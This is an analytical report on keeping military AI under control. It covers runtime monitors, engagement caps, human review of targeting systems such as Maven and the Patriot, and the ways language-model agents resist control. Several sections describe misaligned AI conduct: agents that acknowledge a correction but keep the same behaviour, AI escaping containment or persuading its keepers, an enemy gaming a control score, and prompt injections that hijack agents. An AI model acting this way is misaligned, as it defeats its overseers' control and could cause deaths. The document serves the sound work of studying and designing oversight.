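The same kind of monitor can enforce limits that a commander sets before launch, and draft international rules call for such limits. In the hypothetical search for enemy armoured vehicles, the commander cut the area to 4 square kilometres, which held about 80 vehicles at any moment. A lorry at 30 km/h crosses that square in four minutes. If all the traffic passes through at that speed, 20 new vehicles enter every minute. A weapon active for an hour would then expose about 1,280 different vehicles to a possible mistake, compared with about 280 for one that shuts down after ten minutes.

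Time is also easier to measure than position when an enemy is jamming, because a weapon can carry its own clock, whereas a geofence usually depends on outside signals. A time limit can also act as a crude geofence. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for ten minutes cannot travel more than about 17 km from its launch point, whatever position its satellite receiver reports. That radius is much too wide to keep the drone out of a particular village, but it does keep it out of the next province.

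A cap on the number of engagements limits the harm when recognition fails for reasons nobody foresaw. Suppose a weapon with many munitions searched the original 100 square kilometres and struck everything it flagged. In trial conditions, it would hit about 20 vehicles that are not enemy armour. In dust and low sun, it would hit about 99. With a cap of three, it could hit at most three in either case. The cap does not make any single strike more likely to hit the right target, and it limits strikes instead of deaths, so a lorry and a full bus count the same. It also limits the weapon to three enemy vehicles, so commanders facing a large armoured force would want to raise it.

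Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless once its limit has passed. The safest designs need power to stay armed, so a flat battery disarms them. A design that needs power to disarm could remain dangerous for years after its battery dies. Two independent mechanisms that each fail once in 100 times would both fail once in 10,000 times, but if both relied on the same clock, one fault could disable both. The weapon also has to end up somewhere acceptable, since a drone that shuts down over a market could fall on the people there.

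### When communications fail

The final backup on the X-62A was a pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board, so someone has to decide before launch what it will do if jamming cuts the link to its operator.

Suppose an army launches 100 single-warhead weapons, each of which needs an operator's approval to strike, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. If those 60 stop, the enemy has defeated most of the attack with a jammer. If they continue and each strikes the first vehicle its software flags, about 29 will hit enemy armoured vehicles and 31 will hit something else, at the accuracy seen in trials. In dust and low sun, the number that hit enemy vehicles falls to about 8 of the 60.

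On these numbers, continuing over a road full of civilian traffic is very hard to defend. The case for continuing is much stronger over open sea, where a ship's defences face incoming missiles and almost nothing else, and the crew could die if the system stopped. The right setting therefore depends on the place and the task, so a single setting fixed at the factory would sometimes be wrong.

*Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 collection edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen, makes the military case for letting systems continue without a remote link, because AI can operate where jamming or deep water makes remote control impossible. But a monitor can stop some functions while others continue. A weapon that loses its link can keep flying, navigating and recording while the monitor blocks it from firing, then resume the attack if the link returns.

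Another option is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that the operator has already approved, as the software on some Ukrainian drones does in the last stage of flight. That approval should expire quickly. A lorry at 30 km/h moves about 80 m in ten seconds, far enough to bring it beside a different building. After five minutes, what the weapon would hit may be very different from what the operator approved.

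Each fallback has a weakness. Returning home requires navigation, which an enemy may be jamming along with the link. Circling in place uses fuel, and an enemy who learns that a weapon always circles when it loses contact can jam it and then shoot it down.

### What a monitor cannot measure

Engineers can set limits on position, speed, time and the number of shots because sensors and counters can measure them. They have no such measurement for whether a person is a combatant, which may depend on whether that person belongs to an armed force, is taking a direct part in the fighting or is trying to surrender. Two people in the same field carrying the same object on their shoulders can look identical to a camera but have opposite legal status.

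Using a classifier would not solve this problem. Engineers could define h as the classifier's confidence minus 0.99 and let the weapon fire only when h ≥ 0. The formula is valid and a monitor could enforce it without error, but the monitor would guarantee only that the confidence score was high. In the vehicle search, detections scored at 99 per cent were right less than half the time. The monitor would therefore depend on the untrusted component. *Physical AI* requires extra evidence on whether the scores of learned permission checks are accurate, which conditions the checks cover and whether they work fast enough.

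Proportionality is no easier to turn into a formula. A monitor could forbid strikes within 200 m of any building on a list of schools and hospitals. That would be worth doing, but it would protect only the buildings on the list. If outdated data caused the strike on the school in Minab, a monitor using the same data would have allowed it.

Some targets are easier to identify by measurement. Radar can measure speed, height and direction, and an object flying towards a ship at 600 m/s a few metres above the water is very probably a missile. A monitor is much more useful on a weapon that attacks only such objects than on one that searches a town for fighters.

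*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a proof about an idealised model, a guarantee against disturbances up to a stated size, and success in hardware tests should not all be labelled "safety" without qualification. Military buyers could apply the same rule. Engineers can check the claim that a drone will not leave an area if its position error stays below 40 m. A commander who is told that the drone is "safe" might assume that somebody has checked its choice of targets as well.

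### What the undecidability proofs rule out

Some writers make the much broader claim that controlling advanced AI is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that nobody could guarantee containment even if somebody could write down a perfect set of strategies for preventing harm.

The proof supposes that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P finishes. This second program causes harm exactly when P finishes, so Harm could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

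The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, not that any particular program is impossible to check. A program that prints one number and stops will obviously finish, and engineers can write software in restricted forms that they know how to analyse. A weapon whose power cuts out after ten minutes will stop running, whatever its code contains.

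A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program it cannot verify. It will reject some harmless programs, which is consistent with the theorem. A runtime monitor does not need to analyze the program at all. In the braking example, the vehicle stops before the boundary whether its commands come from a neural network or a random number generator, as long as the monitor, brakes and position estimate work as assumed.

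The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discusses the theorem in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and notes that its proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". He still considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, and cites a view among researchers that no confinement can last. The theorem does not establish that conclusion, which rests on what a very capable system might do, such as finding a flaw in its enclosure or persuading someone to open it. The worry is reasonable if a system can rewrite its monitor or talk to the people who maintain it, but much less so for a flight controller that can only send steering commands through a separate computer.

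The theorem rules out a tool that would correctly accept or reject every piece of weapon software developers submitted. A state can still require developers to put the limits on area, time and number in a component small enough for its engineers to verify.

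## What human supervision adds

A runtime monitor cannot identify combatants, so armies usually leave that judgement to people. A supervisor makes an attack safer only by catching the machine's mistakes in time to stop them.

### What a supervisor has to do

To prevent a wrong strike, a supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what the machine is about to do and on what evidence, decide whether to allow it, and act before the weapon hits.

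Supervisors find it hard to notice problems when almost nothing happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, recalls a US general describing air defence crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To help supervisors, a machine has to make doubtful cases stand out without raising so many alerts that people start to ignore them.

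To understand a system's classification of an object, a supervisor needs to see the evidence as well as the result. A supervisor shown only a label such as "tank, 97 per cent" has nothing to check. It would help to also show the image, its date and the most similar civilian vehicle.

The setting that matters most to the decision is the weapon's default while the supervisor is still deciding. With a person in the loop, the weapon holds fire until that person approves the attack, whereas with a person only on the loop, it goes ahead with the attack unless the supervisor intervenes in time.

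Human intervention requires a working link, a machine that obeys, and somebody to give the order. Language-model agents sometimes accept a correction and then do not follow it. The order can also come late. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024, the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the investigation quoted by Marine Corps Times (2025).

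A failure at any of the four steps lets a wrong strike through. If a supervisor succeeds at each step nine times in ten, independently, they stop only 66 per cent of wrong strikes. If time is so short that the last step succeeds only one time in five, the figure falls to 15 per cent, even if the supervisor is attentive.

### The time budget

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system sends one reviewer 300 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 96 seconds for each, without a break. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can complete only 48 of the 300.

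If 10 per cent of 300 proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, 15 errors still pass, or about one every half hour. Review nearly halves the share of approved targets that are wrong, from 10 per cent to about 5. That is a useful reduction, but it provides much less assurance than "a human approves every target" seems to offer.

The table assumes that a ten-minute check catches 90 per cent of errors, and that reviewers never reject a correct proposal.

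| How the proposals are reviewed | Proposals decided | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 96 seconds on each | 300 | 15 |
| One reviewer, ten minutes on 48, the rest approved unchecked | 300 | about 26 |
| One reviewer, ten minutes on 48, the rest held | 48 | about 0.5 |
| Seven reviewers, ten minutes on each | 300 | 3 |

The rule for unchecked proposals matters more here than the reviewer's skill. If the army holds them, it loses 252 proposals, most of them correct, so commanders will face pressure to let them through.

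*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. Checking each of the first 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The US military could find 21 people, so a shortage of time to check targets is largely the result of staffing decisions. However, ten minutes may be far too little to check a building whose use has changed.

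However, armies adopt these systems partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that a US Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does better, but some of them would have been able to spot a mistake. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

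### When the reviewer sees what the machine sees

More time helps much less if the reviewer can check each proposal only against the data that produced it. Suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong proposals come from out-of-date records and 10 from misread images. The reviewer might catch eight of the misread images but none of the errors from old records, because those proposals match the records. The reviewer would then catch 27 per cent of the errors and miss 22. Doubling the time for each check would change little, because the reviewer still could not detect the 20 errors from old records.

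Giving a reviewer new evidence can prevent more errors than adding a second reviewer. A second reviewer looking at the same screen would probably miss the same 20 errors. A single reviewer with that morning's drone footage might catch 16 of them, reducing the number that pass from 22 to 6.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

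The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. The Patriot's classification settings were very broad because its programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's normal descent fitted these settings. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

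The crew also had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power with no warning to the aircrew. The human in the loop followed the rules of engagement but had almost no way to discover that the machine was wrong.

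US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command's summary said that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the coordinating headquarters then labelled its path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not say how.

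Hawley gives a fuller account, which differs from the official one in places. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers kept on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries' software was still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto the jet. If Hawley is right, the safeguard introduced after the first accident helped cause the second, because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the order would do.

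The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The batteries hit two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The share was high because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, the same problem as in the search for rare tanks.

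Training had made matters worse. According to an Army briefing covered in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley says it did not substantially lengthen their training. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

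Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, not from the technology. The Patriot cases only partly fit this argument. The crews trusted the system too much, but its criteria had also been set too broadly and it lacked the codes it needed.

### Experiments on automation bias

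Accidents show that people can trust a machine too much, but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

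Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer to AI than none. Switching after AI advice rose by about 3.5 percentage points in harder rounds and by about 1.7 points when the AI was described as extensively tested. These figures measure influence, not error, because switching was the right choice when the advice was right and the first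 answer was wrong.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that wrong AI advice led cadets into error 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

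Cadets also used what they were told about testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the source as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). This is a good reason to give operators honest test results for the conditions they are working in.

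It is less clear that military training explains the difference. The cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later, and the paper states that its results cannot prove the cause. The test also probably makes people look more independent than they would be in targeting work. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first.

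The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates the problem of distrust relative to excessive trust. The 516 cadet trials behind it roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the cadet. In many of the supposed rejections, the cadet was therefore probably already right and had nothing to change.

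In both experiments, the advice was an identification with no explanation. A language model can add a fluent argument for its recommendation, and neither experiment tested how that affects a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A well-written paragraph arguing that a building is a command post could therefore make a wrong proposal harder to reject.

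### Target-recommendation systems in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, according to Kahn and colleagues. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's suggestions, but Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

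If they are right, the most important human decision was how high a score to require, and it was made before any reviewer saw a name. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 people on a list a 90 per cent chance of being a combatant. If the scores are accurate, about 100 of those people are not combatants. If a commander accepts 80 per cent instead, a list of the same length could include about 200 non-combatants. The reviewers do not set that threshold, and even with plenty of time they might see nothing wrong with a name that met it.

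Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in the Iran war. Officials said much less about the strike on the school in Minab. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians, while Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. TIME (2026) reported that President Trump suggested another country could have fired the missile. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that no US official has offered evidence for his suggestion that Iran might have Tomahawks.

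By June, the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. Airwars puts the death toll at at least 157, while UN and Iranian officials had earlier put it at 168.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. It said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call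 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, so AI's exact role remains unresolved.

The reported findings fit the earlier explanation that people had kept outdated records. A system can pass on an old label, and a reviewer can then trust the result more because it came from a sophisticated system. Better evidence existed. An Associated Press video on Dailymotion quotes a US official as saying that an analyst had identified the building as a school years before, but that the information had not spread more widely through US intelligence and military agencies. The school also had its own website, which a reviewer with ten minutes and instructions to look beyond the target database might well have found.

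### Two conditions for meaningful human control

David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike at Minab. Even if he is right, that person may not have had control in any useful sense. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control in their paper on autonomous systems. They adapted these conditions from a theory that people are responsible for actions that come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

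The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and procedures, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do, its possible effects, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

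At Minab, the presence of a school was a decisive reason not to strike. If the press accounts are right, the process would have approved the same coordinates whether the building held soldiers or children, so it failed the tracking condition no matter who gave the final approval. The shooting of the F/A-18, as Hawley tells it, looks more like a failure of tracing. The officer who gave the order did not have its effect in mind, and whoever designed the automatic mode was not accountable for that engagement.

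Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot. A ship's defences over open sea could satisfy both if speed and height reliably separate missiles from everything else and the captain understands the system's limits. Review by a person who has 96 seconds and an old database might satisfy neither. The theory is therefore more useful than counting people in the loop, and it is relevant to the GGE's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

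The theory sets no threshold for how responsive a system has to be, and no army or machine responds to every relevant reason. Armies could at least measure part of this responsiveness. In an exercise, testers could take proposals that reviewers had approved, change one decisive fact in each, such as making the target a school instead of a barracks, and put the new evidence where a careful person would find it. The share of altered proposals that the process stopped would show how well it responds to that kind of reason.

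### Whether automation can reduce harm

People also make terrible mistakes on their own, and a supervisor can overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified it correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Automated systems can also respond in time when people cannot. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

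A more accurate machine can reduce harm even if people check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose the error rate in the 300 proposals falls from 10 to 1 per cent, and the reviewer, trusting the machine more, catches only a tenth of the errors instead of half. About 3 errors would pass in each shift instead of 15, so fewer people would die by mistake, even though the reviewer would catch only about one error every three shifts.

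That gain disappears if the army uses the better system to strike more often. With 3,000 proposals at the new rates, 27 errors pass. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. AI can therefore make each strike more accurate without reducing civilian harm.

There is little support so far for the claim. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and tore off a third man's arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but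 a person fatally misjudged what it was doing.

A rise in civilian deaths after an army adopts AI does not prove that AI caused it, because the intensity of the fighting or the rules of engagement may also have changed. A fair comparison would need the total number of strikes and the civilian harm per strike against similar targets, with and without the system.

Automation has a better chance of reducing harm when it can stop a strike but not propose one. A checker that wrongly blocks a strike costs the army time. If it misses an error, the army is no worse off than without it, unless reviewers have become less careful because they expect it to catch everything. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command tightened its procedures after Minab and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence. Such software might have found the school if it had searched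 recent images and the public web instead of the same target database.

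## How language-model agents weaken control

A reviewer who checks proposed targets judges one output at a time, but an AI agent built on a language model takes a long series of actions, and the person who set its goal may never see most of them. Suppose a staff officer types, "Find out what is crossing the river and keep the brigade informed." The agent splits the goal into steps, searches reports, requests drone footage, records what it finds and sends a summary. Each step builds on the result of the one before, so a mistake in the second step can affect the tenth.

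Older military software accepts a fixed set of commands, which testers can at least list. A language-model agent accepts any sentence as input, and its behaviour also depends on every document it opens. It can change its plan while it works, its tools can have effects outside the computer, and its running account of events may differ from the operator's.

### Six ways to lose control

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) derives six failures from these abilities. Sahoo reasons from how agents work in general and doesn't document the failures in any fielded military system, so the cases that follow are invented.

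An agent can misread an instruction. For example, an officer might order it to "clear the road for the convoy", meaning that police should hold back civilian traffic, and the agent might draft a request for strikes on the vehicles parked there. Sahoo adds that an enemy can encourage such misreadings by planting false reports that influence how the agent interprets a genuine order.

An agent can also accept a correction without changing its behavior much. For example, an agent told to stop treating a farm as a command post might acknowledge the order and delete the label, but then schedule the same drone flights over the farm as "route security".

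Sometimes an agent gives its stored evidence more weight than what its operator tells it. For example, an agent may have 40 old reports that a bridge is standing when an engineer at the site tells it that the bridge has collapsed. If it counts the engineer's word as just one report among 41, it will keep sending lorries there.

An agent's small, reversible steps can add up to something nobody can undo. Suppose an agent helping an officer protect a convoy moves a drone closer to a target, reserves two missiles and tells an artillery battery that it is no longer needed. The officer could have reversed any of these steps at first. But by the time the officer looks, the battery has driven away, and the missiles are the only means left of protecting the convoy.

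On a long mission, the operator's knowledge of the situation goes out of date. For example, the operator might think a drone is watching the north bank when the agent moved it south an hour ago. The order "go back to where you were" then sends the drone somewhere nobody intended. Older systems have a similar problem. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 apparently was not thinking about their automatic mode.

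Finally, failure can spread through a group of drones. If one drone has corrupted data and behaves oddly, its neighbours require extra confirmation before they accept orders. The other drones treat this as odd behaviour too, and start requiring extra confirmation themselves. Soon the whole group may be rejecting genuine orders, even though each drone has followed a sensible rule.

### A score for human control

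Sahoo argues that control varies during a mission and that armies should measure it continuously, instead of asking only whether a human is in the loop. The proposed Control Quality Score (CQS) is the lowest of six measures, one for each failure:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Each measure runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

- n₁, interpretation, is 1 minus the average "semantic distance" between what operators meant by a set of test orders and what the agent took them to mean.
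- n₂, correction, is the change in behaviour divided by the change the operator wanted, relative to a target and capped at 1.
- n₃, belief, is 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's in any key assessment, relative to a maximum gap.
- n₄, irreversibility, is the share of a budget that remains. Each use of a tool costs between 0, for reading a database, and 1, for transmitting permission to release a weapon. The commander sets the total.
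- n₅, freshness, is 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, relative to a maximum time.
- n₆, coherence, is the share of the group that responds correctly to test commands and keeps to its last confirmed orders.

Taking the minimum prevents five good results from hiding a bad one. The score then determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
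|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Operators check the agents more often and send more test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets are frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents protect themselves and hold position; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

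Software outside the agent imposes these restrictions, for example by removing the agent's access to tools. This is the strongest part of the design, because the restrictions hold whether or not the agent cooperates. Runtime monitors work on the same principle.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with a constructed scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Sahoo chose the numbers, so they show how the score is supposed to behave but provide no evidence that it would behave that way in the field.

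| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones become confident of the target, which the commander has not endorsed, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts every drone to reversible actions.

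At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's disputed assessments to neutral, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. The score recovers to 0.71. After a scheduled check at minute 45, it reaches 0.86, and normal operations resume.

### Checking the arithmetic

The final figure of 0.86 is inconsistent with the paper's formula, which takes the minimum of six measures. One of these, irreversibility, is 1 minus the fraction of the budget spent so far. Spending can only grow, so with a fixed budget this measure cannot rise. It was 0.71 at minutes 28 and 33, so the final minimum cannot be higher than 0.71.

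The scenario gives each drone a budget of 5.0, so a score of 0.71 means that 1.45 has been used. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to clear part of that spending or raise the budget to about 10.4. An appendix does let commanders "authorize budget replenishment", but the scenario mentions no such decision. Even then, the score would have risen because the commander had granted new permission, and the drone's earlier transmissions still could not be recalled. Without such a decision, the score could be no higher than 0.71, and the drones should have stayed under elevated monitoring.

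The budget also conflicts with the response levels. Once a drone has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, n₄ drops below 0.6 and the drone may take only reversible actions. Most of the remaining budget is therefore unusable, and the rule that a drone must pause when its budget runs out would rarely apply.

The drone's disobedience doesn't affect the score of 0.58, which comes entirely from the belief gap. Sahoo writes that the minimum captured the compound effect of the two failures, but a minimum reflects only the lowest value. The correction measure of 0.67 is 0.4 divided by a target of 0.6, which keeps it above its alert threshold of 0.6. At minutes 0 and 33, the paper in effect divides by 1. Using 1 throughout would have put the score at 0.40, on the edge of minimal autonomy. The paper may use different targets for different corrections, but it doesn't say so.

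Coherence stays at 1.0 even though one drone in eight is not following its orders. By the paper's definition it should fall to 0.875, which would still count as normal. In a group of armed drones, one that ignores orders could do all the damage.

Engineers could repair most of these problems by rescaling the budget, fixing the targets and reporting the worst drone's result as well as the share of drones that obey. It is less clear whether anyone could measure the inputs.

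### Measuring meaning and belief

Sahoo gives no formula for the semantic distance and lists its design among the framework's limitations. Similarity of wording would be a poor choice, because "strike the vehicle north of the bridge" and "strike the vehicle south of the bridge" differ by only one word. The interpretation score is also an average, so an agent that reads 99 of 100 test orders perfectly but takes "abort" to mean "continue" in the other still scores 0.99.

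Testers can compare an agent's reading of each order with a written record of what the order meant. In the field, nobody writes such a record for every order, so it is unclear how n₁ could move from 0.95 to 0.91 during a mission. An army could instead have the agent turn each order into a short form listing the area, time, type of target and permitted actions, and have the officer confirm it. A mismatch on an entry such as "may fire" would block the action, even if the rest matched.

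Beliefs are harder to measure because the operator would have to state a numerical confidence for every important assessment and keep it up to date. The agent can also give a number, but its next action may not depend on that number. Engineers can check some of this without relying on the agent's account. For example, a record of where a drone's camera pointed shows whether the drone stopped following the false target. Engineers can also count tool calls and the minutes since the last check.

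The belief measure is also flawed because it treats disagreement as lost control even when the agent is right. Suppose an agent finds a school's website and becomes 95 per cent confident that a listed barracks is a school, while the operator's confidence is 5 per cent. The gap of 0.9 would lower the score to 0.1 and stop the drones, which is a good result. But the commander could then reset the agent's assessment and have it rebuilt from the same outdated database that misled the operator.

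An enemy can also exploit the score. In the scenario, false data disabled part of the mission for about five minutes without damaging any drones. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. That would make the attack harder to plan, but an enemy who can widen the belief gap far enough does not need to know the threshold.

### Planted instructions

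The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material such as a website or database, and an agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes. A language model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text, and training only imperfectly teaches it to separate the two. Military intelligence can't limit its agents to trusted documents, as an office can, because much of its work consists of reading what the enemy has written.

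Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The attackers could see more of the agent's conversation than a real enemy usually would. However, if attempts were independent, an enemy who made 200 of them at a success rate of 0.5 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

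Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on two of them, and reproductions of well-known published attacks also failed. By the rule of three, no successes in 140 attempts puts the attack success rate below about 2 per cent, but only for attacks like those tested.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 cooperating agents search adaptively for wording that would make a target model take an action unrelated to its task. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. They succeeded in 34 scenarios against the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, and in 90 to 99 against each of the other six. Within 150 tries, weaker models running the search succeeded against Gemini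 4 Argon in at most about 3 per cent of scenarios, while a copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 per cent. A model's measured resistance can therefore fall when a better attacker appears, even if the model has not changed.

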